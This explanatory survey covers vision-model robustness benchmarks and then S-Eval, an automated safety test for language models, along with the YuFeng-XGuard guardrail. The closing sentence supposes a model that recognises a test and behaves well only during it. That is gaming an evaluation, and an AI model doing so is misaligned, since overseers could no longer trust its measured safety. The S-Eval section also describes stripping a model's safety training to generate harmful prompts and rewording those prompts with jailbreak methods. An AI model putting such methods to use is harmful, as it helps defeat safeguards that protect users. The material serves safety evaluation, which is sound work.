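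The mAP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from 37.4 on COCO to 16.4 on the new images, a loss of about 56 percent. It scored 25.1 in bad weather but only 9.8 on sketches, which have neither colour nor texture. Better detectors usually do better on both datasets, so the authors also calculate "effective robustness", the part of the score that ordinary progress doesn't explain:

effective robustness = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

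The factor 0.45 comes from a line fitted to 11 classic detectors. A detector with 40 mAP on COCO should therefore score about 18 on COCO-O. If it scores 22, its effective robustness is +4.

Across more than 100 detectors, the backbone, which extracts features from the image, affected robustness most. Replacing it in Faster R-CNN raised effective robustness from −0.41 to +4.33, while the best change to the detection head raised it only to +0.62. Detectors built on large models with extra training data did best, but Mao and colleagues warn that those models may already have been trained on cartoons and sketches.

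Older robustness methods again had mixed results. Training on images with altered styles, which had helped detectors with synthetic corruptions, raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4. RobustDet, a detector trained to resist adversarial attacks, scored 13.7, compared with 18.7 for the ordinary version. It had also lost 11 points on COCO itself, while its effective robustness barely changed, from −0.18 to −0.28, so its poor result on drawings seems to come from its general loss of accuracy.

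### The price of adversarial robustness

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the training settings differ. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gathers 27 methods in one toolkit, with one common set of training settings for convolutional networks and another for transformers, adjusted where a method required it. dblp also lists a five-page paper on a toolkit for robust vision, by four of the same authors, at the 2025 CIKM conference. Some results changed when reproduced in *EasyRobust*. The group's own Discrete Adversarial Training scored 24.61 percent on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, compared with 30.15 percent in the original paper, but it did slightly better on ImageNet-R.

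The toolkit's model most robust to attacks is an adversarially trained Swin-B, a mid-sized transformer. It classifies 75.05 percent of clean ImageNet images correctly and 47.42 percent under AutoAttack at 4/255. An ordinary Swin-B reaches 83.4 percent on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. But the adversarially trained model withstands far stronger attacks. The ordinary version's accuracy fell to 21.3 percent under the five-step attack in the Robust Vision Transformer paper, even though that attack could change each pixel only a quarter as much as AutoAttack could.

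Even so, the robust model can misclassify more than half of all images under attack, including over a third of those it would otherwise get right. That may be acceptable for a filter backed by human reviewers, but not for one that must stop nearly every banned picture by itself.

Researchers usually compare such figures on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. EasyRobust uses the same 5,000 ImageNet images for its attacks. Before the toolkit appeared, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) had already reported a higher score than its best in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, with a Swin transformer that reached more than 60 percent robustness at 4/255. The difference probably comes partly from model size, since EasyRobust leaves out the largest networks, and partly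 from the study's careful tuning of data augmentation, weight averaging and pre-training.

### Attacks and natural shifts are different problems

Chen is seventh of ten authors on Liu and colleagues' 2025 study in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, which covers 55 models. It is the group's most direct evidence on whether resistance to attacks also helps with natural changes. Liu and colleagues conclude that, for a given architecture, the two kinds of robustness trade off. The table shows part of their results as percentages. Higher is better, including for ImageNet-C, where they subtract the error from 100.

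| Model and training | Clean | New backgrounds and viewpoints (ObjectNet) | Corruptions (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Altered styles (Stylized-ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 75.9 | 17.9 | 23.3 | 35.4 | 7.4 |
| ResNet50, adversarial | 66.1 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 40.3 | 13.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ordinary | 83.8 | 26.3 | 53.2 | 51.3 | 21.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarial | 77.1 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 56.8 | 23.6 |
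| ViT-B, ordinary | 75.8 | 13.2 | 34.3 | 32.8 | 10.9 |
| ViT-B, adversarial | 73.4 | 12.7 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.2 |

Adversarial training made the two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-B, worse at handling unusual backgrounds, viewpoints and corruptions, but better at recognising drawings and images with altered textures. "Natural robustness" is therefore too broad a term. The authors attribute the pattern to a greater reliance on shape. Cartoons preserve an object's shape, but shape helps less when the object is small or seen from an odd angle, which fits the large losses of the adversarially trained ResNet50 on ImageNet-E.

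ViT-B is an exception to the trade-off. Adversarial training reduced its clean accuracy only slightly and improved its results on corruptions, renditions and altered styles. A likely reason is that the ordinary ViT-B was poorly trained, since large transformers tend to overfit when trained on ImageNet alone. Pre-training on 14 million images raised its clean accuracy to 84.6 percent and its ImageNet-C score to 57.5, far above the adversarially trained version.

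Greater robustness to attacks may not bring greater robustness to natural shifts, and the group's own experiments support this objection. The two can improve together, as they did with the Robust Vision Transformer and Discrete Adversarial Training, but in both cases the evidence on attacks comes from tests with small perturbation budgets. Of its 27 methods, EasyRobust lists three as suitable for both problems, 22 for natural shifts alone and two, including standard adversarial training, for attacks alone. A company choosing among them first has to decide whether it is more worried about sellers who alter their pictures on purpose or about ordinary pictures unlike those in its training data.

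## S-Eval and the automated safety testing of language models

A program can score an image classifier by checking its answers against the correct labels. A language model replies to open questions in free text, so someone has to write the questions and judge the answers. Many earlier safety tests relied on people for this. Others used multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark but reveal little about what a model will write when someone asks it for something harmful. In *S-EVAL*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to write the questions and another to judge the answers. The team, from Alibaba and Zhejiang University, published a revised version in 2025 at ISSTA, a software-testing conference.

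### Writing and selecting the prompts

S-Eval starts from a list of 102 risks in eight dimensions: crimes and illegal activities, hate speech, physical and mental health, ethics and morality, data privacy, cybersecurity, extremism, and inappropriate suggestions (reckless or inaccurate advice on finance, medicine or law). The list has up to four levels. Regional discrimination, for example, comes under bias and discrimination, which belongs to social ethics, which belongs to ethics and morality. The levels let a tester see whether a model has a general problem with ethical questions or fails on one kind of prejudice.

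The model that writes the prompts is a version of Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat that the authors retrained to undo its safety training, since ordinary chatbots tend to refuse such work. It can start from the definition of a risk, from keywords and documents about it, or from an existing prompt, which it rewrites in less direct terms. This produces the base risk prompts, which are plain requests meant to draw out a harmful answer. The same model then creates the attack prompts by rewording each base prompt using ten known methods of getting around safety training.

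Retraining greatly increased the share of prompts that passed the later selection. Yuan and colleagues asked three models for 1,000 prompts each about crime. GPT-4 refused 80 percent of the requests, and only 12.3 percent led to a prompt that passed. The original Qwen-14B-Chat refused none, but only 19 percent of its prompts passed, compared with 82.8 percent for the retrained version.

The selection has two steps. The first removes near-duplicates among prompts about the same risk, using the score

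S = 0.2 · (similarity in meaning) + 0.8 · (similarity in wording)

Two prompts count as duplicates if S is above 0.55. Wording has four times the weight of meaning, so two prompts with similarities of 0.95 in meaning and 0.30 in wording score only 0.43, and both stay. The collection may well contain many versions of the same request.

The second step removes prompts that are too harmless. Several language models answer each prompt, and the judge scores every answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). A prompt stays only if its average score is below 0.95. For example, a prompt is removed if three models' answers score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. If the last answer scored 0.40 instead, the average would be 0.79 and the prompt would stay.

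The full set has 220,000 prompts: 10,000 base risk prompts in Chinese, 10,000 in English and ten attack prompts for each of these 20,000. The English prompts used in the experiments correspond to the Chinese ones, so the full set probably has closer to 10,000 distinct requests.

### Judging the answers

The judge, which the authors call a safety critique model, is another retrained Qwen-14B-Chat. To train it, they collected 100,000 answers to 10,000 risky questions from ten models. GPT-4 labelled each answer as safe or unsafe and explained why, and specialists corrected its mistakes. The judge gives a label, a score and a short explanation.

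Its verdicts go into two measures:

safety score = safe answers to base risk prompts ÷ all base risk prompts

attack success rate = harmful answers to attack prompts ÷ all attack prompts

GPT-4o answered 540 of 1,000 Chinese base risk prompts safely, a safety score of 54.0 percent. It gave harmful answers to 4,022 of the 10,000 corresponding attack prompts, an attack success rate of 40.22 percent.

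Both figures depend on the judge being right. The authors checked it on 2,000 answers that people had labelled. The table shows each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe answers it catches and the share of safe answers it passes.

| Method | Chinese (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching typical phrases of refusal | 74.12 | 70.19 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 78.00 | 72.36 |
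| LLaMA-Guard-2, a guardrail model from Meta | 76.23 | 69.32 |
| S-Eval's judge | 92.23 | 88.23 |

S-Eval's judge outperforms GPT-4-Turbo mostly because it misses fewer unsafe answers. It caught 88.98 percent of the unsafe answers in Chinese, while GPT-4-Turbo caught 58.27 percent. For both models, more than 90 percent of the answers they labeled unsafe were actually unsafe.

The comparison favours S-Eval's judge, however, because all 2,000 answers came from Qwen-7B-Chat, a smaller relative of the model the judge is built on. The judge had also learned S-Eval's definition of harm, which GPT-4-Turbo and LLaMA-Guard-2 had not. It might do worse on other models' answers, or be biased towards answers in Qwen's style. *DialogGuard*, a 2025 study of how to test replies in sensitive conversations, lists S-Eval among the systems that use a language model as a judge, and warns that small changes in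 set-up can substantially affect how well such judges work.

Yuan and colleagues offer two checks against bias. In the first, at least three of the four methods in the table agreed on 88.5 percent of the Chinese answers and 83.7 percent of the English ones. This is limited evidence, since four coin tosses produce at least three matching results 62.5 percent of the time. The second check is stronger: across 12 models tested in English, safety scores from S-Eval's judge and LLaMA-Guard-2 had a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect linear match). Since LLaMA-Guard-2 doesn't belong to the Qwen family, this makes it less likely that the S-Eval judge's relation to Qwen models distorts the ranking. However, the two judges could still disagree about how often each model fails.

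The abstract also says that the process "requires no human involvement". This fairly describes running the test, but building it took a lot of human work. Professionals with years of experience in content review wrote or collected the first prompts, devised the rules for rewriting them and corrected the judge's training labels.

### Results for 21 models

The authors tested 21 models from 2023 and 2024 on a sample of 1,000 base risk prompts and 10,000 attack prompts in each language. Newer models have replaced all 21 models, but the scores are still useful for seeing how the test behaves. The table shows some of the results in percent.

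| Model | Safety score, Chinese | Safety score, English | Attack success, Chinese | Attack success, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErnieBot-4.0 (Baidu) | 79.70 | 87.60 | 36.54 | 46.42 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 73.10 | 71.50 | 49.49 | 48.20 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 66.60 | 77.40 | 61.86 | 52.44 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.70 | 60.00 | 33.99 | 32.80 |
| GPT-4o | 54.00 | 52.00 | 40.22 | 33.21 |
| Gemini-1.0-Pro | 53.90 | 41.90 | 53.04 | 58.84 |
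| Yi-34B-Chat | 46.70 | 39.30 | 53.82 | 54.73 |

These scores are far lower than those on older tests. On AdvBench, a set of 520 hand-written harmful requests, GPT-4o scored 97.12 percent in Chinese. Yuan and colleagues treat the lower scores as evidence that S-Eval reflects safety better, but the scores are low partly because the selection removed the prompts that models answered safely, so a score of 54 percent doesn't mean that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to nearly half of all harmful requests. The wider spread of scores is a better argument for S-Eval. After removing outliers, the authors measured a spread of 30.62 points on the Chinese prompts, compared with 5.74 on AdvBench, so S-Eval separated models whose scores on the older test were close together.

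ErnieBot had the highest safety score in both languages, and Yuan and colleagues think an external filter may be the reason. If so, the table compares a whole service with unfiltered models such as Qwen-72B-Chat. The Chinese testing standard avoids this by using the model's output before any filtering.

A model with a good safety score on plain requests could also be vulnerable to attack prompts. ErnieBot gave harmful answers to 12.4 percent of the plain requests in English but 46.42 percent of the attack prompts. GPT-4o gave harmful answers more often to the plain requests than to the attack prompts. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct had the lowest attack success rate in English, at 16.90 percent. The paper's text wrongly gives the lowest rate as 21.77 percent, which is the figure for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat.

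S-Eval also counted a request as broken if any of its ten attack prompts succeeded. On average this happened for 98.58 percent of requests in Chinese and 95.59 percent in English. Real attackers can try many times, but using ten prompts also gives the judge ten chances to flag a safe answer by mistake. Its accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flags about 4.5 percent of safe Chinese answers and 7.7 percent of safe English ones. If those errors were independent, a model that answered all ten prompts safely would still count as broken 37 percent of the time in Chinese and 55 percent in English. The true rates are probably high, but the reported figures should not be taken as precise.

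Three further experiments looked at what affects safety:

- **Language.** Some models were much less safe outside their main languages. Baichuan2-13B-Chat fell from 77.4 percent in English to 33.9 in Korean. The authors conclude that safety decreases as a language has less training text, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo averaged 56.0 percent in English and 46.15 in Swahili, yet did better in Bengali (53.0) than in French (51.5). ChatGLM3-6B had its best score in Korean because it often answered with irrelevant or repetitive text. Google Translate had also translated the prompts, and the authors translated the answers into English before judging them, which may have added errors.
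- **Size.** In three model families, safety rose with size and then fell for the largest model. LLaMA-2 dropped from 85.1 percent with 13 billion adjustable weights to 77.2 with 70 billion, and Qwen from 73.5 with 14 billion to 71.5 with 72 billion. With 1,000 prompts, chance could easily explain Qwen's drop but not LLaMA-2's. Three families are too few to establish the general threshold that the authors propose.
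- **Randomness.** Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness. Yuan and colleagues found that adding it made models less safe, but they used only prompts that the same model had answered safely without it. The score started at 100 percent and could only go down. The experiment does show that a single safe answer is no proof that the next one will be safe.

The prompts have also become easier for newer models. An August 2025 entry on IS2Lab's *S-Eval Leaderboard* (2024, since updated) gives an openly available reasoning model a safety score of 91.2 percent, compared with a best score of 87.6 percent in the 2024 paper. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models with their own Chinese questions and found unsafe answers to 0.93 to 3.35 percent of plain queries. When they reworded the queries as attacks, the rate rose to 11.68 to 30.05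 percent. Testers may no longer learn much about current models from plain requests, at least without rewriting and reselecting them as S-Eval allows.

### From a test to a guardrail

One way for a company to address failures found in safety tests is to add a guardrail model. For its guardrail model *YuFeng-XGuard*, released with a technical report in January 2026, AAIG adopted S-Eval's taxonomy and added a ninth dimension for risks involving minors. The model has two versions, both built on Qwen3. The full version has 8 billion adjustable weights, and the faster one has 0.6 billion.

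A guardrail has to be quick, since every user waits for it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the developers gave each of the 28 risk categories its own token, with another for "safe". The first token that the model writes is its decision, and the probability it assigns to that token serves as a confidence score. For a predicted risk category c,

block if s_c ≥ τ_c

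where s_c is the confidence and τ_c is a threshold that the operator sets for that category. A service for children might choose a low threshold for pornography and accept more false alarms.

If the operator wants an explanation, the model writes it after giving its decision. The explanation can help a human reviewer, but it cannot have influenced the decision. When the developers had the model explain first and then decide in one experiment, its F1 score on answers fell from 80.63 to 78.34. (F1 combines the share of unsafe items that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.) Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions removed this loss, but the developers left this training out of the final model because it did little for the fast mode. The explanations are best treated as arguments for a reviewer to check, since they may not show how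 the model reached its decision.

Operators of the full version can also change the rules by writing a new policy into the model's instructions, without retraining it. In one of the report's examples, an online marketplace bans a list of goods that includes hunting tools. A user asks for marketing points that stress a mousetrap's ability to catch weasels. The model assigns the request to the new category with a confidence of 0.67, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it and a threshold of 0.8 would let it through.

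To teach the model this flexibility, the developers generated training examples in which a new rule either confirmed or reversed the usual verdict. YuFeng-XGuard scored an F1 of 91 on a test with newly added marketplace rules, compared with 77 for OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B. When an existing category was widened or narrowed, its F1 fell to 75 and about a third of its flags were wrong, so an operator who edits a category would have to test the new rule before relying on it.

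On ordinary prompts, the full version of YuFeng-XGuard averaged 82.8 F1 over ten public benchmarks, ahead of PolyGuard-7B at 79.4. The whole lead comes from S-Eval, whose data was also a key part of YuFeng-XGuard's training, and a benchmark of over-refusal, the tendency to block harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Without these two benchmarks, YuFeng-XGuard averages about 86.7 and PolyGuard 87.2. Leaving out S-Eval is fair, but over-refusal matters to any business with customers, and YuFeng-XGuard scored 41.9 on that benchmark, far better than PolyGuard's 10.3. On answers, YuFeng-XGuard's lead over Alibaba's own Qwen3Guard-8B disappears when S-Eval alone is removed.

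The test by Yang and colleagues is better evidence because they work at other organisations, mainly the Chinese company iFLYTEK and its affiliate SparkShield. They compared seven safety judges on about 35,000 answers to reworded Chinese queries. YuFeng-XGuard had the highest F1, at 59.65, and caught the largest share of unsafe answers, 63.52 percent. It also wrongly flagged 12.43 percent of the safe ones. Because it missed more than a third of the unsafe answers, a company couldn't rely on it alone.

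### Safety assessment inside a company

The two systems imply that industrial safety testing should be automatic enough to repeat whenever a model, a law or a method of attack changes. They also imply that results should come with reasons a reviewer can check, and that operators should be able to decide what counts as a violation. A list of 102 risks also makes it easier to assign each problem to the people responsible for fixing it.

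According to Yuan and colleagues, an industrial partner already uses S-Eval to test several language models that serve millions of users. The 2025 version names the partner as Alibaba. The 2024 paper doesn't identify the models, report how many problems the tests found, or describe any case in which a bad result delayed a release. In their review of automated attack testing, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) credit S-Eval with making measurements reproducible in operational settings, but they describe the published system and did not audit its use at Alibaba.

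Outsiders can check some of the tools. IS2Lab provides the prompts on its project page, *S-Eval* (2024), but warns that the public set mixes "only a few high-risk prompts" with lower-risk ones. The licence forbids commercial use, and anyone who wants a full automatic evaluation has to contact the team. Alibaba-AAIG's *Octopus*, another judge, has been public since October 2025. Like the original judge, it is a retrained Qwen model, and it was trained on S-Eval data, so it cannot serve as an independent check on the original. YuFeng-XGuard is more open, as the hosting page for Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B* (2025) lists its weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

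S-Eval would cover only part of what the Chinese standard requires. Yuan and colleagues drew on American and European policy documents and on the rules of Google and OpenAI, and they cite no Chinese regulation. Both cover many of the same risks, including discrimination, pornography, terrorism, privacy and trade secrets. But S-Eval has no separate categories for subversion of state power or separatism, which would have to fit under political extremism or social disruption. It does have a dimension for cybersecurity, which is not one of the standard's five groups.

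Automatic generation would help a company meet the standard's requirement for monthly updates, but the standard also requires people to check at least 1,000 answers. None of the 11 models that Yuan and colleagues tested in Chinese reached the standard's 90 percent pass rate on S-Eval. They might still have passed an official test, because S-Eval excludes easy questions. More importantly, S-Eval's two scores don't measure excessive caution, while the standard limits how many legitimate questions a model may refuse.

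Both systems also concentrate on what a model writes. An AI agent can do harm through a series of actions, such as opening files, sending messages and making payments, even if each sentence it writes looks harmless. S-Eval does not test such sequences, and YuFeng-XGuard classifies text. This gap is common. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), which presents a newer safety test, lists the lack of agents among its limitations and describes plans to examine intermediate actions and tool use. Some developers now build separate guardrails, such as inclusionAI's *SingGuard-NSFA*, for agents.

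S-Eval also does not test for deception by the model. Its taxonomy includes psychological manipulation and the destruction of humanity, but only as subjects a user might ask about. A model that recognised the test and behaved well only during it would get a high score.
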